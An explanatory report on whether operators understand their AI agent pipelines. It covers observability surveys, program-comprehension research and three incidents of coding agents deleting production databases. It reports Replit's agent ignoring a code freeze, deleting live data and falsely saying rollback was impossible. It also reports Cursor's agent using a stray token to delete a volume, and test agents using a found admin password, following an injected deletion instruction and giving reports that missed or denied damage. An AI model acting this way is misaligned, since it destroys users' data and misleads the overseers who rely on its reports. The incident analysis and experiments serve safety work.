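Companies that sell monitoring and security software have published larger surveys of businesses that use agents. The share of respondents who can see what their agents are doing ranges from 6% to 89%, depending on how each survey defines seeing.

The highest figure comes from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (2026). LangChain, which sells an agent-monitoring product called LangSmith, ran a public survey for two weeks in late 2025. It received 1,340 responses, 63% from the technology industry and about half from companies with fewer than 100 people. Of the respondents, 89% said they had "some form of observability" for their agents. Observability is how well someone can work out a system's internal state from the records it emits. Only 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, and 52% tested their agents on a prepared set of cases. Among respondents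 with agents in production, 94% had some observability and about 72% had full tracing.

In a survey by the security company Illumio, 84% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The respondents came from ten markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

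Illumio also found that 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without such approval. These findings can both be true, because a company may have stopped approving password resets while still approving every change to its live systems. In Illumio's survey, only about three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system unchecked.

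Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security software for agents. Cequence says the respondents work at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that are deploying or evaluating agents, so some may not run any yet. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 33% limited agents to the permissions their job requires, known as least-privilege access. Cequence's announcement left out "at least somewhat", which makes the gap look wider. The gap is wide either way, and it suggests that many of these leaders had not checked what their agents could access.

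The 65% in Mascellino's title is the sum of two answers. TechInformed reports that 29% of respondents had seen an agent exceed its scope with measurable impact, and 36% had caught a near miss. About a third knew of no such case, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because these companies may not know which agents they have.

EMA reports that 47% of respondents cannot reliably list all their agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 53% of them have an automated central inventory, 18% keep a manual one and 28% have only partial visibility. EMA therefore counts every manual inventory as unreliable, though a careful manual list of a dozen agents could be accurate.

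*State of Observability 2026* (2026), by Splunk, a Cisco-owned company that sells monitoring software, draws on responses from 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* that 38% of respondents said their organisation had not clearly decided who is responsible for monitoring AI. For 42%, the main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. While 85% considered it important to have visibility into hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), fewer (58%) said their organisation could monitor for them effectively.

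Monte Carlo, which sells software for monitoring data and agents, surveyed 260 AI practitioners and leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. The public summary of its report, *Agents in Production* (2026), describes a measurable gap between how quickly companies deploy agents and how mature their operations are, but gives no percentages to compare with other studies.

The lowest figures come from surveys that asked about complete visibility. The security company Netskope (2026) asked about an organisation's whole AI pipeline. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of the security company Rubrik, asked more than 1,600 IT and security leaders about all the agents in their environment. According to IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen*, Rubrik's researchers think even their low figure is probably too high.

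| Survey | What respondents said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Some form of observability for agents | 89% |
| Illumio, reported by Zorz | Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| LangChain | Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% |
| Splunk, reported by Palmer | Effective monitoring for possible hallucinations | 58% |
| EMA, reported by SecurityInfoWatch | An automated central inventory of agents | 53% |
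| Illumio, reported by Zorz | The ability to see and audit every agent action | 49% |
| Rubrik, reported by IDM | Full visibility into the agents in their environment | 23% |
| Netskope | Sight of the full scope of their AI pipeline | 6% |

The samples also differ, so differences in wording cannot explain the whole range. Illumio's two figures, which are 35 percentage points apart, are the cleanest comparison because the same people answered both questions.

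Survey answers also depend on the respondent's role. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked leaders and practitioners an identically worded question. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) reports that 50% of leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. Illumio, EMA and Rubrik all surveyed decision-makers or leaders, who may know less about daily practice than the people who run the agents. All of these sponsors also sell something they say will close the gap they found.

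### Why confidence and tools do not measure understanding

Observability tools differ in what they record. The shop's operator could truthfully tell LangChain that she has observability even if the shop stored only its final decisions, which are not enough to reconstruct the kettle refund. Even a complete trace helps only someone who can find the fault in it, and researchers have to measure that skill by experiment.

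Operators' confidence is even weaker evidence of how well they understand their pipelines. An operator whose pipeline has never visibly failed has had little reason to try explaining one of its runs, so she may not know that she can't. A team that has just spent a week investigating a failure may understand its pipeline better but report less confidence.

A survey could test understanding directly. A researcher could pick one of last week's runs at random, ask the operator what each part received and why the pipeline acted as it did, and check the answers against the trace and by repeating the run. To test prediction, the researcher could change a line in a prompt, ask the operator which of twenty past cases would now come out differently, and run each case several times to check. EMA came closest to such a test when it asked whether companies could easily produce a complete audit trail of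 one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. About 46% said they could not, but EMA did not ask the rest to produce one.

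## What research on inherited software found about maintainers

Researchers have long studied people who maintain systems they did not build. Many companies depend on programs whose developers left years ago, and when one breaks, a maintainer has to find out how it works. An operator who took over the refund pipeline from a departed colleague would be in a similar position. She could understand every line of every file and still not know how the files fit together or why anyone had written them that way.

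### How programmers get to know unfamiliar code

A programmer can read unfamiliar code from the bottom up, working out what each line does and grouping the lines into larger steps. She can also work from the top down, starting with what the program is for and looking for the code that does each job. Suppose a shop's billing software charges a customer twice. Working from the top down, a maintainer guesses that the program retries failed payments and searches for the code that does so. She then reads that code line by line to see whether it can retry a payment that went through, and runs the program with a test payment to check.

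Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues (2012), in *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?*, watched 28 developers at seven companies work. Each developer chose a real task, talked through it for 45 minutes, and was then interviewed. Nine voiced guesses about the program and then tested them. One expected a list of printed values to be identical and was surprised that they differed. Sixteen used a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that a person can inspect it. Seven developers at an automotive software company could not run their system because it needed special hardware that individual developers didn't have.

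The developers also avoided understanding code when they could. Fourteen copied existing code or documentation and adapted it. One did so because he didn't know what else used the original and couldn't test everything after changing it. Another pasted in large blocks of code, switched them all off, and switched parts back on until the compiler (the program that translates code into a form a computer can run) stopped reporting missing pieces, without trying to learn how each piece worked. Most of those who copied code said they did it to save effort, and only a few said they wanted to avoid understanding it. From this small sample, Roehm and colleagues hypothesize that developers usually want to finish a task rather than understand the software.

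Developers seem to spend much of their working day understanding code. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) recorded 3,148 hours of computer activity by 78 professionals over two weeks. The developers worked on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies. On average, they spent about 58% of their time on comprehension and the rest on editing, moving around the code and other activities. The share spent on comprehension was higher on released products and lower among senior developers.

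The recording software inferred comprehension from signs such as a mouse drifting over a page, so it may have counted some daydreaming as reading. It also left out meetings, where developers may learn a lot from each other. Earlier, smaller studies, with many student participants, put the share of time spent on comprehension between 35% and 70%. The exact share is uncertain, but a shop that gives its operator an hour a week for the refund pipeline is assuming that a pipeline needs far less study than ordinary software.

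Most academic research on program comprehension uses short pieces of code. After interviewing experienced developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson argue that understanding a whole system is a different activity from understanding a short piece of code. If so, an operator's skill at checking single prompts is a poor guide to how well she understands the pipeline.

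### Naur on the theory behind a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the code is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, a person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world and why it is the way it is, and they can see how best to change the program when the world changes.

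Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A wrote it, and group B had to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. The additions would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

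His other example is a 200,000-line program for monitoring factories. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full-time for years and could not think of any more documentation that would help them. Customers' programmers had the documentation and thorough guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice the problem only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought newcomers had to learn the theory by working alongside people who already had it, and that rebuilding it from documents alone was "strictly impossible". Changing a program well means seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur thought nobody could write rules for that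 skill, just as nobody could write rules for recognising a face.

But people learn a lot from texts that don't contain rules. A maintainer can study how a program handles twenty cases and get a good sense of how it should handle the next one. The blogger codepoetics makes a similar objection in *Holding A Theory*, arguing that people can learn part of a program's theory from the program itself. Naur's examples don't rule this out. Group B's first designs were poor, but group A corrected them before anyone could see whether group B would have learned from its mistakes.

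Soon after calling it impossible to revive a program's theory, Naur describes revival as costly at best and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. This weaker claim is much easier to believe. It also matters less to a maintainer, who doesn't need the original programmers' theory if her own is good enough to predict what her changes will do.

### Knowledge kept in people's heads

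Field studies support Naur's view that programmers carry much of what they know in their heads. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, interviewed eleven Microsoft developers and ran two surveys, answered by 104 and 176 developers. The interviewees could describe their product's design and history in detail without notes, and had written down almost none of it. In the first survey, 66% said that understanding the reasons behind a piece of code was a serious problem. Only 17% said the same about understanding code they had written a while ago.

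When reading the code didn't answer a question, the developers usually asked a colleague. Almost every team had a "team historian", often its longest-serving member, who handled these questions. A developer who got an answer rarely wrote it down, so the next person had to ask again. Some felt the answer wasn't authoritative enough to record. Others worried that adding a comment under their own name would make them the expert.

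The evidence about documents is less clear. Interviewees told LaToza and colleagues that people seldom read design documents once the work was done and almost never updated them, but survey respondents said their teams kept 51% of them up to date. LaToza and colleagues could not reconcile the two accounts. Roehm and colleagues later found that 21 of their 28 developers relied mainly on code and its comments, while four relied mainly on documentation. Ten developers said it was exhausting to work out the reasons behind code, but the observers did not see anyone record the reasons for their own code.

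If knowledge is in people's heads, it matters how many people have it. Programmers measure this with the truck factor, the number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before a project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used each file's history to work out who knew it well enough to maintain it. They then counted how many people they had to remove, starting with those who knew the most files, before fewer than half of the files had anyone left who knew them.

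Forty-five projects had a truck factor of one, meaning that the loss of one person would be enough to leave the project in serious trouble. Another 42 had a truck factor of two. Together they made up 65% of the projects. Linux had a truck factor of 57.

Avelino and colleagues then asked developers whether losing these people would cause trouble, and got usable replies from 62 projects. Developers on 30 of them at least partly agreed that it would, and those on 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else would take over. Two projects had already lost their main author and survived. In one, some problems went unfixed for a long time before a volunteer stepped in. A developer on the other credited good documentation and colleagues ready to teach newcomers. A third project was almost inactive after its main author's employer stopped maintaining it.

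A popular open-source project can draw on many volunteers, so these recoveries may have little bearing on a shop with one operator. They do suggest that a low truck factor puts a project at risk but doesn't guarantee that it will fail.

### Cognitive debt

AI has made it possible for a team to lose track of a program while the people who wrote it are still there. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) recalls seeing something like this in a university entrepreneurship course where student teams built products over a semester. Around the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

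When a team takes shortcuts that leave its code messy, it makes extra work for itself later, which programmers call technical debt. Storey adds cognitive debt, the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, the lack of written goals, limits and reasons. The refund pipeline could have all three kinds of debt.

| Debt | Where Storey locates it | Example in the refund pipeline |
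|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | Two policy files contain conflicting rules |
| Cognitive | People | Nobody can say what would change if the checker read the customer's message |
| Intent | Documents and other records | Nobody wrote down why the payment tool stops at £200 |

Each kind of debt can make the others worse. If nobody recorded the reason for the £200 cap, a new operator can't form an accurate picture of the payment tool. She may then work around the cap by splitting large refunds into several payments, which makes the pipeline messier.

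Storey thinks AI adds to cognitive debt because people can accept code from a model without working out any of how it behaves, as they would have to do at least in part if they wrote it by hand. She also cites a study by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong. A team could therefore lose understanding without noticing. Her warning signs include changes with unexpected results, reluctance to change the system, and newcomers who can't get up to speed even with documentation.

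Storey's article proposes a framework and contains no measurements. The student team is a single case with no comparison group, and student projects ran into this kind of trouble long before AI. Some readers of her first blog post on the subject replied that good specifications, reviews and tests would prevent the problem. Storey agreed in principle, but argued that AI lets a system's structure change faster than even a disciplined team can absorb. She leaves open how much cognitive debt is acceptable, since managers have always relied on work they don't understand in detail.

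Storey recommends that developers explain to each other code they did not write, and that they record their decisions and the options they rejected. She warns against letting a model write all the documentation, because the team would then have the documents without the understanding. In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) demonstrates a prototype tool on the tool's own code. It guides people along a path from users' needs to design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests stops on the path and flags outdated ones, but people decide what to include and check that the links are right.

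### What programmers learn when AI helps them

If Storey is right about the cause, programmers who use AI should understand less of what they have just worked on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something close to this in a randomised experiment for Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

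The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Scores within the AI group varied a lot with how people used the assistant. According to Anthropic, the four people who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and their members chose how to work, so the two people who averaged 86% may have been more curious or more able than the others.

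The software engineer Goedecke points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that GPT-4o was already old at the time, and that half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping its code. When those people were excluded, the AI users were 25% faster. He accepts that people who delegate a task learn less from it, but suggests that they may make up for this by doing more tasks. An engineer who learned 75% as much per task but finished twice as many would learn 50% more. Goedecke isn't sure that this happens in practice.

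The experiment is also only indirect evidence about cognitive debt. The quiz tested knowledge of Trio rather than of the programs participants had just written, and participants took it right after the tasks. It measured what individuals knew, whereas Storey's concern is what a team knows after months of work.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) comes a little closer, because it tested what students remembered of their own code. Of the 26 students who worked without AI, 22 could accurately recall a line they had just submitted, compared with 14 of the 29 who used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI users and 4% of the others could not recall any line. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on at least one of the tasks, and a person can understand a program without remembering its wording.

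Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying gained about a quarter more from a single session than those who couldn't, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In the review's other cases, too, people who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for finished work. A builder who has an agent write a pipeline's scaffold is asking for finished work, so she would probably benefit from questioning the agent about the result before deploying it.

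### How far the comparison with pipelines holds

Old code is easier to experiment on than a pipeline. Given the same input and stored data, most programs do the same thing every time, so a maintainer can often refute a wrong guess with a single run. The refund pipeline may grant a refund on one run and refuse it on the next, even for the same case. Suppose it grants the kettle refund in 70% of runs with the instruction about generosity and in 50% without it. The operator would need about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. She can automate these runs with the payment tool disconnected. But if she changes the line and relies on a single run, as a maintainer of old code often can, she may well draw the wrong conclusion.

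An operator who rents a model can run it as often as she likes but can't read it, the opposite of the problem Roehm's automotive developers had with their system's code. This makes Naur's advice to learn from the people who built the system less useful. The pipeline's builder can explain why she told the drafter to be generous to long-standing customers, but she can't be sure how often that instruction will lead the model to override the thirty-day rule, because she never had a theory of the model.

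In other ways, a pipeline is easier to understand than old code. Reading Naur's monitoring program at five seconds a line would take nearly seven weeks of full-time work. An operator could read the refund pipeline's prompts in minutes, although the scaffold might take longer. She can also ask a model to explain the scaffold's code, which models are good at. In 2026, a code-review model found a hidden bug in Claude Code. Group B could have asked such a model whether the compiler already contained what the group needed, and the answer was in the documentation. But a model can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. If the operator asks why the payment tool stops at £200, the model might suggest fraud prevention when the real reason was a term in the shop's contract with its bank.

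The finding about lost reasons therefore carries over most directly. Like a line of code, a line in a prompt doesn't record why someone wrote it, so anyone who inherits a long prompt should recognize the Microsoft developers' difficulty with other people's reasons. The dependence on a few people probably carries over too. If one employee wrote all of the shop's prompts, the pipeline has a truck factor of one. Short prompts make it easier for a successor to start again, but she may have less time to do so, because a hosted model lasts only until its developer retires it. An old program can run for years on the same machine after its team has gone.

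The 58% figure for time spent on comprehension doesn't apply to pipeline operators, because programmers spent much of that time reading code, and an operator may learn more from running cases. Operators probably share programmers' habit of avoiding comprehension, and the habit is more dangerous in a pipeline. A programmer who copies code and edits the copy usually leaves the original working as before. An operator who is afraid to change an old instruction may likewise add a new one below it, but the new instruction can change how the model applies the old one.

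## Three production databases deleted by coding agents

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents at three small businesses deleted production databases, the ones real customers depend on. The operators published detailed accounts, so readers can compare the operators' beliefs about their pipelines with what was true. The operators were mostly wrong about ordinary matters, such as which database the agent could reach and what would happen to the backups, rather than about how language models work.

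### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days using it to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The database held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

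Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, and after some queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the live data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and it said it had.

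A software team can enforce a freeze by making its systems reject changes. Lemkin's freeze existed only as written instructions to the agent, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one. SaaStr also didn't know that the development and live versions of the app shared a database, which was how Replit set up all its apps at the time.

The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin seems to have believed it. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that also reverses database changes. The rollback worked. SaaStr blames the false claim on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the agent answered so confidently.

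Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, agreed that the deletion "should never be possible" and offered a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Dhaka Stream reports that he also said Replit had backups and that a user could restore a whole project with one click. Replit then separated development databases from production ones, gave the agent access to its documentation, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

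### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering. He teaches Terraform, the program involved in his accident. Terraform creates and deletes databases, servers and networks in the cloud. It records what it has created in a state file, and its destroy command deletes everything listed there.

Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he wanted Claude Code to move a second project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Claude Code advised him to manage the two projects separately, but he combined them to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

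Grigorev had recently changed computers. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he thought the state file was in online storage, but it was still on his old machine. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and planned to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. He had set Claude Code to run commands without asking, so it was already creating them when he noticed. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new duplicates.

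While the agent did that, he copied an archive with the old production state file to the new machine so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, overwriting the new state file, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed finishing the job with the destroy command, on the grounds that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been good advice before the state file was overwritten. Grigorev believed the state file still listed only the duplicates, so he let the command run. It deleted the course platform's database, servers and network.

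He didn't panic at first, because AWS made a backup every night at two o'clock. Then he found that the backups were gone too. He hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS could also delete its automated backups. AWS's support staff told him the request had explicitly specified deleting everything. They found a snapshot he could not see from his own account, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1.9 million rows. He had to buy a higher level of support to get this help, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

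Grigorev doesn't blame Claude Code for running a command that he saw and didn't stop. But he says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run the destroy command, because he knows what that does. He understood each step, but he lost track of which ones the agent had already taken.

Checking the agent's proposals one at a time would probably not have saved the database, because each proposal seemed reasonable. A list of what the destroy command was about to delete would have been more useful, since it would have included the production database. Grigorev now reviews Terraform's plans himself and runs the commands by hand. He has also switched on deletion protection, moved the state file online, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night, a program restores a copy of the database and checks that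 it works. Most of these measures limit the damage without requiring him to understand the agent any better. Whether such limits can replace understanding is also a question for the law on human oversight.

### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its database to 24 April 2026. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when it encountered a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it searched for an access token (a password for programs), found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion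 took nine seconds and erased the production database, which was on that volume.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't realize it gave full access to his Railway account. He also thought his backups were safe, but Railway had stored them in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy he could still reach was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

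He blamed Cursor for marketing safeguards that didn't work, and Railway for giving every token unlimited power. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says narrower tokens existed, but admits the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API, the interface that other programs use, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

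The two sides also described the backups differently, and both were partly right. Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". But Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster, which Crane evidently didn't know about when he wrote his account. Once Crane reached Railway's chief executive, the company restored the data within 30 minutes, both men told ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

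Other customers have misjudged Railway's safeguards too. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call, apparently without using an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the API documentation stated. The employee didn't mention off-site copies, although the customer had asked about them.

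After the PocketOS recovery, docrocket-mad, a customer whose live data had been deleted by a command run inside the database, asked Railway to check the same disaster backups. According to a reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway could not undo such commands because its safeguard covered the loss of a volume, and this volume was intact. The customer complained that Railway's article about PocketOS had implied wider protection.

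Crane put great weight on the explanation the agent gave when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. A model's stated reasons for its actions are weak evidence of what caused them. The explanation, as Crane quotes it, also omits the token from the unrelated file, without which the agent could not have deleted anything. The token's permissions are more useful than the agent's explanation for learning how to prevent another accident.

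### What the operators could have checked

| Incident | What the operator believed | What was true | What saved the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | An instruction would stop all changes, and afterwards that rollback was impossible | Nothing enforced the freeze, and Replit could roll the database back | Replit's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | The state file listed only new duplicates, and nightly backups would survive | It listed the production system, and the backups went with the database | A snapshot that only AWS could see |
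| PocketOS | The token had a narrow purpose, and the backups were separate | The token could delete any volume, and the backups were in the volume | Railway's off-site copies |

These are mostly failures to list what is in the pipeline, which includes the agent's permissions, the data it can reach and the location of the backups. The operators could have looked most of this up. Replit's documentation described the rollback, and Railway's described what happens to backups when someone wipes a volume.

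People rarely look up what they think they already know. Crane had been wrong about his token since the day he created it. "I thought we were protected," he told ABC News. Grigorev had never fully tested whether he could restore his backups. His new nightly test is useful partly because it will reveal any mistaken belief about the backups while the database still exists.

The operators also relied on their agents for information about the system. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, but Claude Code correctly advised Grigorev to keep his projects separate and correctly explained that Terraform could find no existing resources. An operator could not have judged from the tone of these answers which ones to trust.

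### An experiment on what limits the damage

Three incidents can't show which precautions work, because nobody knows what would have happened with different settings. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) varied the settings deliberately in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*. They registered their hypotheses before the main run, built a fictional online shop in each of several database products, and marked some records as protected. They then compared each database before and after the agent worked on it, without relying on the agent's report of what it had done.

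In one part of the study, a script with no AI involved made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, on four products. Without preparation, the mistakes permanently destroyed protected records in 68 of the 80 applicable combinations of product and mistake. With a basic backup made according to the vendor's instructions, they did so in none. This confirms that the instructions work, but the test was easy because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake, so no later records were at risk, and never let an agent delete it.

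In the other part, six small models that anyone can download ran as agents on nine products, in 9,468 trials. The tasks contained hazards that the agents weren't warned about. In one task, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and asked to free space at once. In another, it was asked to summarize support notes, one of which contained an instruction to delete all cancelled orders.

With default settings, the share of trials that permanently destroyed protected records ranged from zero on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Agents deleted a lot of data on Cassandra too, but it takes a snapshot before a table is emptied or removed, so the researchers could restore the data. On the other products, more than half of the trials with losses destroyed only a backup copy of the orders. Most of those losses came from a prompt that told the agent to remove everything not on a list that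 omitted the backup. The person who wrote such a prompt would be at fault, because the agent followed its instructions.

Kaya and colleagues also gave agents the restricted permissions that most vendors recommend. These stop an agent from removing whole tables but usually let it delete rows. Not counting losses of the backup copy, the results varied greatly between products.

| Product | Trials that lost original records, default permissions | Same, restricted permissions |
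|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 48 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Kafka | 14 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| MySQL | 31 of 432 | 29 of 432 |
| PostgreSQL | 21 of 432 | 21 of 432 |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from a command that empties a whole database, which the restricted permissions forbid. The researchers had put production data in the database where every connection starts, which made this mistake easier. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, the agents did much of their damage by deleting rows, which the restrictions allow. On the disk-space task, some agents that could not empty a table deleted its rows instead. An operator who sees "restricted permissions" in a settings menu therefore needs to know which operations are still allowed.

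Some agents also used a credential they had found, as Cursor had done at PocketOS. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables. Restricted agents saw it in 106 of the main trials and used it in 24, usually after the database had refused a command. One model accounted for 20 of the 24. In most of these cases, the agent was trying to make a change that the user had requested but the agent's permissions didn't allow.

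Agents caused damage in 739 of the main trials. In at least 149 of those, or 20%, the agent left no usable account of what it had done. Almost all the agents that wrote no report had run out of their 15 turns, so a longer limit would probably lower that share. Of the 616 reports that agents wrote after causing damage, at least 26 missed or denied it. The 149 and the 26 are minimums because the researchers reread only the reports that their scoring program had flagged. They advise operators to find what needs restoring by comparing the database with an earlier state, rather than relying on the agent's report.

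The study has serious limits. The models were small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and ran on one laptop, so the rates are weak evidence about Claude Opus or other leading models. The researchers tested each product on only 36 versions of the tasks, repeated with different models and random settings, so 432 trials provide much less evidence than 432 different tasks would. They added many of the analyses after seeing the first results, including the one on original records and the one on the password. No independent person checked the scoring program. The researchers also make a database tool, which is a possible conflict of interest, though they found no support for four of their seven hypotheses and published every deviation from their plan. They tested commands inside databases, whereas the agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deleted the infrastructure the databases ran on, so a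 recommended set of database permissions would not have stopped either agent.

### Agents that lose their memory in a restart

Operators can lose data even when an agent issues no destructive command. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examines what happens when companies run agents in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs. Platforms such as Docker routinely stop, restart and replace containers, so builders are expected to store anything of value outside them. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, is designed for agents that remember conversations, wait for a person's approval and resume interrupted work. The documentation for each describes its own side correctly, but neither explains what a builder must do to make them work together.

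Mastouri and colleagues derived 14 such obligations from the documentation and looked for them in 433 open-source agent systems. Of the 265 systems that had to keep information between requests, 37% would lose it in a restart and 42% would lose it when the platform replaced the container. The researchers then caused such events on 12 systems. Fourteen of the 16 failures they predicted occurred, and nothing failed in the seven cases where they predicted no failure.

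LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds for running work to finish after it receives a signal to stop, but Docker kills the program after 10 seconds by default. In all eight deployments the researchers could check, the time allowed before the program was killed was too short.

An interrupted agent may also repeat a step when it resumes. Suppose the refund pipeline pays the refund for the kettle, and the container restarts before the pipeline records the payment. The pipeline may then pay again. An operator who read the prompts, the payment tool's code and the trace of a normal run would find nothing wrong, because the fault appears only when a restart falls between making the payment and recording it.

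These are public projects that use one framework, and many may never have served paying customers, so commercial systems could do better. But the researchers successfully predicted from files and documentation how particular systems would fail, which is encouraging because operators could do the same. Repairs are harder, since only about two in three of the 122 that developers had made fully restored what was missing.

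### Why public reports give no failure rate

For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate reports. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Most concern attacks, security flaws or researchers' demonstrations. In 92 cases, a system failed without any attacker, as Replit's agent did, and 87 of those caused real harm.

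A failure that harms nobody seldom becomes news, and the operator may not notice it, so the 95% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often such failures cause harm. The registry also can't be used to calculate how often agents fail. Ninety-two failures would be alarming in ten thousand runs but remarkably few in ten billion, and nobody knows how many agents were running or how much they did.

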